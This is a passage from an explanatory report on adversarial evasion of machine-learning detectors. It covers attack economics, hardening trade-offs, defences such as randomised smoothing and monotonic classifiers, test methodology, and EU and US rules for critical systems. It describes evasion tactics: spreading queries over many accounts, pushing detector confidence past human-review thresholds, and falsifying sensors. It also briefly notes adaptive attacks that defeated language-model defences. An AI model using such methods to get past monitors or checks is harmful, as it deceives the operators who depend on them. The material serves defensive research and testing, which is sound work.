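In this case, a limit of 20 tries reduces the risk more than hardening does, and the two together reduce it to 2%. Evtimov and colleagues recommend such limits because attackers in their tests seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% of practitioners said outsiders could make no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit.

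A limit on tries works only if the attacker cannot get around it by opening more accounts. If each account allows 20 tries, someone with 15 accounts gets 300. MITRE's case files describe a much larger campaign in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to send its Claude models 16 million queries. The companies wanted to copy the models' abilities, not evade a detector, but they averaged fewer than 700 queries per account, so even a fairly strict limit on each account might not have stopped them.

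Different versions of the same malicious file often fail to get past a detector for the same reason. Suppose the detector recognises 95% of malicious files however the attacker alters them, while each altered version of the other 5% has a 20% chance of passing. The average chance per try is 1%, but an attacker who makes 300 versions of one file succeeds only about 5% of the time, because the file is probably one that the detector always recognises. An attacker who makes ten versions of each of 30 unrelated files has a 75% chance of getting at least one through. A defender therefore needs to know how many different approaches an attacker has, as well as how many tries.

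Attackers can also learn from failure, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, compared with 39% if the chance per try stays at 1%. Delaying responses, as Facebook does, makes this learning harder.

**Punished failures.** Suppose each failed try has a chance *r* of getting the attacker caught, and the attacker continues until they succeed or are caught. The chance of success is then

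$$P = \frac{q}{q + (1 - q)\,r}$$

With *q* at 1%, an attacker who is never caught eventually succeeds. If 1% of failures lead to the attacker being caught, the chance of success drops to 50%, and if 5% do, it drops to 17%. A malware author who tests files on a private copy of an antivirus program doesn't risk being caught this way, but an intruder whose failed attempts alert the security staff does, as does a loan applicant who has to give a real name.

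Attackers also have to pay for their tries. If one costs €1, including labour, and has a 1% chance of working, a success costs €100 on average. If hardening reduces the chance to 0.1%, the average cost rises to €1,000. An attacker who gains €500 from a success would profit before the hardening but not after. Hardening can therefore be useful even if enough tries would still fool the model. But if an AI agent reduces the cost of a try to 10 cents, the attack becomes profitable again.

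### When hardening is worth its cost

Hardened models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a company can afford to lose. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost through hardening, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c<sub>n</sub>*, and a successful attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The two models are then equally costly when

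$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\right]$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, hardening pays only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. Other values of *p* and *c<sub>a</sub>* give very different answers:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
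|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The same | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | The same | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times | 8.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 times | 8.6 |

The equation leaves out the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues estimate hardening can multiply by 100 to more than 1,000. It also treats the share of attacks as fixed, although criminals will send more of them to a model they find easy to fool. A company that sees few attacks today may therefore see more once someone finds a method that works.

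Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate how common attacks are. If a company finds no attacks in 3,000 checks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 is an attack, provided its staff would recognise one. But no practical sample is large enough to distinguish a rate of one attack in a million from no attacks at all.

Hardening is easiest to justify for spam, phishing and malware filters. Attackers test them constantly, can often practise in private, and lose little when an attempt fails. Raff and colleagues agree that hardening is justified for products that anyone can buy and take apart. In their review of eight well-known cases, they considered it one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's antivirus software, but suggested simpler measures for most of the others. There is a similar argument for hardening language-model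 agents that read outside content.

Raff and colleagues also recommend hardening for governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other businesses' products. A bank may still have cheaper options for some decisions, such as checking payslips and limiting repeated loan applications. For voice identification, they suggest accepting calls only from registered phones.

Most companies have less reason to harden a model that outsiders cannot reach, such as one that forecasts a shop's sales from its own records. Hospitals have been more attractive targets for ransomware than for adversarial attacks, because ransomware is easier to carry out and pays better. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore set up reliable backups before it hardens a diagnostic model.

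The case for hardening is harder to judge for power grids and water plants. No incident in ATLAS involves an evasion attack on such a system, and protecting the network and its sensor signals should come before hardening. But a state-backed intruder may get past that protection, and the damage could be enormous, as in the last row of the table. Hardening is therefore worth considering for models that could hide a dangerous condition, such as a plant's anomaly detector, but an operator gains little from hardening a model whose mistakes only waste energy.

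## Making models less susceptible: defences and how they are tested

Many published defences worked only against the attacks that their inventors tried. In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that claimed to protect image classifiers from attackers with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes new attacks that defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on changes to the images.

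### How hidden gradients create false confidence

All seven defences interfered with the gradient. An attack such as PGD stalls when the gradient is zero, wrong or erratic, even if adversarial examples are as common as before. Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of interference.

Some defences converted inputs into discrete steps. One turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually alters none of these digits, which leaves an attacker without a gradient. The inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues cut it to 0% by computing the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from the reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone.

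Another defence resized and padded every image at random, and its inventors thought it computationally impossible to attack so many variations at once. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Later attacks on speech recognisers similarly averaged over simulated rooms.

The third cause was a very long computation, which made gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. One defence used a second network to clean up each image bit by bit. Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning with a simple approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

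Models that process programs or tabular data often lack useful gradients even when no defence hides them, because the outputs of feature extraction and decision trees change in jumps rather than smoothly. Withstanding a gradient attack may therefore be very weak evidence that a malware detector is robust.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past 12 defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

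### What adversarial training assumes

The two ICLR defences that held up both used adversarial training. This method assumes that the trainer can produce the kinds of changes a real attacker would make. PGD generates these changes quickly for images, but a realistic attack on a program has to alter a working file and check the result.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training a model on unrealistic changes protects it against realistic ones. They did so because unrealistic changes are much faster to generate. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one malware file's features, while an attack on the real file took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, generating 20,000 training examples would take 40 seconds with PGD and more than ten days with real files.

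For text, it helped a little. They trained classifiers either on random-looking typos or on the synonyms chosen by TextFooler, then attacked them with TextFooler:

| Texts | Accuracy under attack, no adversarial training | Trained on typos | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

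Using four times as many typos did not close the gap. The texts with typos were clustered in the model's internal representation, so training on them left much of the boundary between the classes unprotected.

Detectors of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) resisted every attempt by a realistic attack after training on records altered by PGD, even though none of those records obeyed the rules of network traffic. The two attacks happened to push the features in nearly the same direction. For malware, the directions differed, and training on unrealistic examples gave hardly any protection. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) also found that gradient-based training did little against attackers who alter actual programs, and recommends training on the attacker capabilities that the defender wants to resist.

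An engineer cannot easily tell beforehand which of these cases applies, so a detector trained on convenient changes still has to be tested on realistic ones before anyone relies on it.

The cost in ordinary accuracy also varies a great deal. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, trained several kinds of neural network on tables, with and without adversarial training. Their attack obeyed the rules that link the fields:

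| Data and network | Ordinary accuracy before | After | Accuracy under attack before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Phishing addresses, STG | 93.3% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 77.3% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care, STG | 77.7% | 62.6% | 50.3% | 45.2% |

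The accuracies appear to cover only the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as loans that will default. If so, a network with 0% accuracy has probably learned to approve everyone. Djilani and colleagues later trained STG on the same loan data and got 81.5% accuracy under attack, so these collapses may come from the training settings rather than the type of network. A bank would notice a collapse this large in any routine test. A loss of a few percentage points is harder to spot and may still be expensive when a model handles millions of cases.

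### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against changes to the input up to a certain size, whereas adversarial training gives none against an attack that the trainer did not think of. Smoothing assumes that the input consists of numbers and that the overall size of a change is a sensible measure of what an attacker can do.

The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the winning answer on a share *p* of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than

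$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers every classifier that would give the winning answer on a share *p* of the noisy copies, and looks for the one that a change *δ* would harm most. This turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The change reduces its share of winning answers to

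$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as *δ* is smaller than *R*.

The plant monitor with 400 sensors is an easy case because its boundary is flat. With *σ* = 0.5, the alarm sounds for 97.7% of noisy copies of the fault, and the radius is 1.0. The guarantee therefore covers any shift of less than 0.05 in all 400 readings. The attack described at the beginning shifted each reading by 0.1, an overall change of 2.0, so the guarantee would not have applied.

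Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.88 with 95% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to just under 0.6. Each decision also requires running the model hundreds or thousands of times.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the input. On a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was 67% accurate with *σ* = 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

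### Counting edits in programs and text

This kind of distance makes little sense for a program. A byte is a code, and adding 0.07 to it does not produce another byte. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts all the others by one place, so the two versions differ at almost every position.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead measures a change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The method makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a majority vote.

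Random deletion is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit, because an altered byte can influence the vote only in copies where it survives. If an attacker substitutes *r* bytes, a share *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup> of the copies contains none of the altered ones. Even if the detector gets every other copy wrong, the verdict holds as long as

$$\mu - \left(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

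where *μ* is the share of votes for the original verdict. The same bound covers any mixture of *r* edits.

Huang and colleagues applied this to the malware detector MalConv. On one collection of files, deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced its accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median guarantee covered 137 edited bytes. At this deletion rate, the guarantee could not exceed 138 bytes even when the vote was unanimous. Deleting 99.9% raised the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

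A guarantee of 137 bytes covers about 0.06% of a typical file in that collection, far less than the megabytes that malware authors can append. The smoothed detector also resisted four of six published attacks better than the ordinary one, often well beyond the guaranteed distance, although only test results support its resistance beyond that distance.

*AdaptDel* (2025) extends random deletion to text, with an adaptable deletion rate. Edit distance is also a poor fit for text because a single substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "He likes cats" becomes "He hates cats". A classifier that must give both sentences the same label will get one of them wrong. Some researchers therefore certify text only against word swaps from lists of synonyms, so their guarantees don't cover added sentences or deliberate misspellings.

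### Monotonic classifiers

A monotonic classifier makes use of the fact that malware authors can add to a program far more easily than they can remove anything. If every feature of *x*′ is at least as large as the same feature of *x*, then

$$f(x') \geq f(x)$$

where *f* is the suspicion score. Adding content can therefore never make a file look safer, however much the attacker adds.

The spam filter from 2004 blocked messages that scored above 2.2, and the spammer got past it by adding words with negative weights. A monotonic version sets all negative weights to zero, so a message with "refinance", "free" and "click" scores 6.0 no matter how many innocent words follow. This defeats the spammer's method, but it also blocks legitimate messages that contain those three words.

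But suppose a mortgage adviser sends a client a message containing the words "refinance", "meeting", "agenda" and "attached". The ordinary filter scores it 3.0 − 3.3 = −0.3 and delivers it. The monotonic filter ignores the last three words, scores it 3.0 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 3.1 would let the adviser's message through, along with every spam message whose only suspicious words are "free" and "click".

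Researchers at the security company Kaspersky applied the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs, in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018). Each new line in the log can raise the program's suspicion score but never lower it, so later harmless actions cannot offset earlier suspicious ones. Accuracy on complete logs fell somewhat. Incer and colleagues built a monotonic detector for program files the same year, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports a 13% loss in that detector's detection rate. The 2019 paper proposes a weaker requirement for PDFs, which protects against insertions only in malicious files and does not require insertions into harmless files to raise the score.

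The features have to be monotonic as well as the classifier. An attacker may be unable to remove a suspicious string but can easily reduce its share of the file by adding others. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that a monotonic classifier is safe from evasion if the attacker can only raise the features. They also chose 40 features that are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of sections, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files. In the table, detection is the chance that a malicious file scores higher than a harmless one:

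| Model | Detection, 40 features | Detection, EMBER | Files that resisted every attack, 40 features | Files that resisted every attack, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotonic models gave up some accuracy and were no safer. With the 40 features, even ordinary models resisted almost every attack, which suggests that most of the protection came from choosing features carefully. But each attack had only 60 seconds per file, and a more determined attacker might succeed against the ordinary models. Only the monotonic models have a proof of robustness, and it holds only while attackers lack the source code.

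*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) presents MalSets, a detector for Android apps that reduces the loss of accuracy. MalSets converts each feature of an app into 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the features. It then multiplies these maximums by weights that are never negative and adds up the results. Adding a feature to an app can raise a maximum but cannot lower one, so it cannot lower the total.

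They tested it over 30 months with five attacks, each of which could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code. No attack evaded any monotonic detector, whereas the strongest one evaded the four ordinary versions below at least 96.5% of the time. The price was a lower F1 score:

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |
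| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |

If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious app and more, a monotonic detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. This was true of 32% of the malware with the usual fixed list of 10,000 features. The figure fell to 3% with MalSets, which can process any feature, including ones that first appear after training.

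The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises suspicious features. It also suits programs better than sensor readings, because an intruder can lower a reading as easily as raise it.

### Protection outside the model

An operator can also protect the system around a model. Simonetto and colleagues describe a check that quarantines any record whose fields contradict each other before the model processes it. An attacker must then keep the fields consistent, but attacks on loan models and power grids have succeeded under that constraint.

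**Physical checks** apply the same idea to machinery. If water flows into a tank half a cubic metre per minute faster than it flows out, and the tank's floor measures 10 square metres, the level should rise by 5 centimetres a minute. A level reading that stays the same must be false. Meters are imprecise, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement. If it accepts a discrepancy of 0.1 cubic metres a minute, an attacker can hide a rise of 1 centimetre a minute, or a metre in 100 minutes. Engineers should therefore also compare totals over several hours, because a steady false difference adds up over time while random errors mostly cancel.

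**Additional sensors** help only if they are independent of each other. If an intruder has a 10% chance of falsifying each of two sensors, and the chances are independent, the intruder will falsify both 1% of the time. If both sensors send their readings through the same control computer, one break-in falsifies both, and the chance stays at 10%. A float that closes the inlet valve mechanically is safer still, because it does not use the network or the model.

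**Limits on queries** can reduce the risk more than hardening does, as in the example of 20 tries. Attackers can use extra accounts to get around a limit, so the operator should count near-identical submissions from all accounts together.

**Fallback rules** set out what happens when the model's output is uncertain or a check fails. Huang and colleagues' detector abstains when the vote is too close. A mail system can then hold the message, and a plant can hand control to an operator. The fallback has to be tolerable even if it happens often, because attackers can trigger it on purpose. If every doubtful reading stops production, an intruder can shut down the plant even without being able to hide a fault.

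**Human review** is limited by time. Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 claims a day and its staff can read 500. If they read only the 500 with the lowest model confidence, an attacker can avoid review by altering a claim until the model's confidence is high. Herzog and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who kept changing each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent to an analyst. The insurer should therefore pick some claims at random. If 1% of claims are manipulated, 100 random checks a day have a 63% chance of including at least one, and three days of checks have a 95% chance, though the reviewers must still recognise the manipulation.

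### How to run a sound test

A test begins with a threat model specific enough for someone else to prove it wrong, such as "The detector still catches 90% of these files after an attacker who knows the model adds up to one megabyte." Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming at least that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust. An operator may still want to record how much effort an attack takes, since having to put in a lot of effort deters some criminals.

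The testers then define which changes are valid. They should alter real objects where they can, and check that the malware still runs or that the currents still add up. Where they have to alter features instead, they should build the known rules into the attack's search. Simonetto and colleagues found that a model's resistance to attacks that ignore these rules was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks that follow them.

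The next step is to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is final. If the defence uses random noise, the attack has to average over that noise. If the defence includes a filter or a physical check, the attack has to get past both that and the model. Using several attacks is better than using one, and an input should count as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose three attacks each fool a detector on 30 of 100 files. If they are the same 30 files, the combined attack success rate is 30%, but if no file appears twice, it is 90%.

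Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has failed because of hidden gradients and not because the model is robust:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model works better than one with full access.
- Random changes succeed where calculated ones fail.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

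The last two signs need careful interpretation for models that do not process images. A monotonic detector should resist attackers who can only add content, whatever their budget. The signs are still useful if testers also let the attacker remove features.

The number of test inputs also matters. Gimenez and colleagues' best models resisted every attack on 200 files, but with so few files tested, the same attacks could still succeed on about 1.5% of files overall.

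As Biggio and Roli recommend, testers should measure performance at many attack budgets and plot the results as a curve. The horizontal axis shows the budget in units that suit the data, such as bytes added, words replaced, sensors controlled or queries sent. The vertical axis shows how often the model is still right. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on phishing addresses, TabNet with adversarial training was 91.8% accurate under attack at the standard budget, but 0% accurate at ten times that budget. A version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%. Testing only at the standard budget would not have revealed this drop. The curve should start at a budget of zero, to show how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. For a physical system, a second curve should show the harm done, such as megawatts of missing capacity.

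Test results apply only to the version tested. Herzog and colleagues retrained their detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps and repeated the attacks on each new version, because any update can change robustness. In another experiment, they added the attacked apps to the training data. The strongest attack's success rate then fell from 100% to 26% against one detector but stayed at 100% against another. Operators should repeat the test after every retraining and after any change to the threshold, the feature extraction or the sensors. For example, if a new flow meter has a wider margin of error, engineers must loosen the physical check, so larger false readings can go undetected even if the model is unchanged.

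## What laws and standards ask of critical systems, 2023 to 2026

Engineers who test a model choose their own attack budgets, but a company that sells the model to a hospital or water plant may also have to satisfy a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, names adversarial examples, and regulators will be able to fine companies that break its rules. US agencies describe the attacks in more detail, but most of their advice is voluntary.

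### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act puts its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Article 15*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and makers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

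The article describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Like Goodfellow's definition, this does not require the change to be small. The article also doesn't prescribe adversarial training or any other defence, so a maker could use authenticated sensor signals or limits on queries to help meet the requirement.

Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but the EU AI Act treats it as cybersecurity. This affects measurement because Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker has tested the system, but neither article sets a minimum level or a test. Article 55 does require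 developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both articles. Paragraph 5 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a loan applicant who asks for €700 less to get past a model is entitled to fill in the form, so it is doubtful whether the paragraph covers this kind of evasion.

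### Which systems are high-risk

Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a regulated product. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III also covers systems that prioritise emergency patients or assess people's creditworthiness.

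Annex I of the EU AI Act lists product laws, including those for medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most software that checks heart recordings for dangerous rhythms would qualify.

Neither annex lists spam filters, malware detectors or weather forecasts, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not cover the models that criminals attack most often.

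In July 2026, the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that forecasts electricity demand to save money would not normally count, but it would if a wrong forecast would put people in danger.

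The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) help with borderline cases. They date from May, before the new definition became law. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, but their own safety laws are to include similar requirements. The July changes extended this arrangement to machinery, including many robots. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

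### Later deadlines and a grace period

The EU AI Act originally required makers of Annex III systems, which include those for critical infrastructure, to comply by 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirements now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

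A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. A detector first sold in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without having to comply with Article 15. It is unclear whether regular retraining would count as a significant change. The exemption also gives makers a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the model harder to attack.

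### Standards that are still unfinished

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits the standard's reference to the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

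The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, so a maker can follow it fully and still have a model that is easy to fool. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies that write the standards, announced its publication in July. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation.

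The standard for paragraph 5 of Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate, but it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Makers may use alternative measures if they justify them in writing.

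The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with a "small perturbation", and its example is an image with added noise. Malware padded with megabytes of harmless content would not fit that definition. The draft's definition of model evasion does not require the change to be small, so testers should use it for programs, tables and sensor readings.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready in April 2027, well before the December deadline.

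The robustness standard is much further behind. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, expected Part 2 of a planned "trustworthiness framework" to cover accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists robustness as a separate Part 5, begun on 4 August 2026. That leaves 16 months for drafting, consultation and approval before the first deadline. AESIA's guide offers practical advice in the meantime but is not binding.

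*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that a general standard is hard to write because the right tests, metrics and thresholds depend on a system's purpose and surroundings. Even a small change in operating conditions can require a very different evaluation. The only robustness document the EU had adopted by then was a generic overview of methods for assessing neural networks.

### The NIST taxonomy

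In the United States, the main official reference on these attacks is NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy published in March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for writing threat models.

The taxonomy describes three kinds of defence against evasion as the most resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a network behaves. It notes that the first two tend to reduce accuracy and that formal verification needs too much computation for many large models. It adds that developers may have to trade robustness against accuracy or fairness, and that nobody has a reliable general method for designing defences.

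The taxonomy is voluntary and does not have "the force or effect of law". It does not specify how much risk to accept, because that depends on how a system is used. A water company can use it to describe an attacker, but not to decide how often its detector can be allowed to fail.

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, by Vassilev and colleagues, with comments due by 18 December. The draft builds on the AI 100-2 series and again covers attacks, defences and unsolved problems. Its abstract refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems", after the US administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI. Like its predecessor, the final version will bind a company only if a contract or another rule requires it.

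### Advice for industrial plants

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumping in a water plant. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from countries including Britain, Canada and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

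The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only with good reason, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in a plant. They also recommend sending data from the control network to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network.

This last measure would make it harder for an intruder to reach the pumps through the AI system. It would not stop an intruder already inside the control network from falsifying readings before they reach the detector, as in Erba and colleagues' experiments. The fail-safes matter more against that attacker. The guidance is also voluntary and sets principles rather than a test that a detector could pass or fail.

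### Medical devices

American rules have more force when a company needs permission to sell its product. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities discovered after sale. It must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure.

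The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information. In January 2025, it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which lists evasion among the threats that makers should consider. A reviewer could therefore ask the maker of a heart monitor what happens when someone injects a false signal into the sensor. The law sets no maximum attack success rate, so what counts as too high depends on the evidence and the reviewer's judgement.

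European medical device law already requires makers to manage information security risks, and Article 15 will add to those requirements in August 2028 unless the law changes again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices into the same group as cars and machinery, so any requirements like those in Article 15 would come through device law instead. The July 2026 regulation did not make this change.

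### One detector in a water plant

If a company sells a learned anomaly detector to a water utility in the EU, its duties depend first on the detector's purpose. The introduction to the AI Act gives monitoring of water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector sold to warn of dangerous pressure would therefore be high-risk. If the company sold the same software only to spot intruders, it could argue that the Act's high-risk rules did not apply. An authority could reply that the detector's failure would endanger health, which is enough to make it a safety component under the new definition.

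If the detector is high-risk, these are the main duties:

| | Maker | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | AI Act, from December 2027: meet Article 15, manage risks, document the system and monitor it after sale | AI Act, from December 2027: follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the detector, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |
| | Cyber Resilience Act, mainly from 11 December 2027: secure the product and fix vulnerabilities | NIS2 Directive, through national law: manage cyber risks and give warning of significant incidents within 24 hours |
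| **US** | No federal equivalent of Article 15; duties come mainly from the contract and general liability law | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018: assess risks, including those to automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan; review both every five years |

NIS2 generally covers medium-sized and larger utilities. The American law covers utilities that serve more than 3,300 people. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or require anyone to test a model against them. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after states and water associations challenged it in court.

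The European maker can assess its own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside body to check AI systems for critical infrastructure. It may also be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. Its declaration under that law would then have to show that the detector reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, which is still the undefined "appropriate level".

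Article 15 does not specify which attacker the maker has to consider or what detection rate would be appropriate. The choice of attacker can make a large difference. In Erba and colleagues' tests, their detector's rate fell from 68% to as low as 12% under attack, depending on what the attacker knew and which sensors they controlled.

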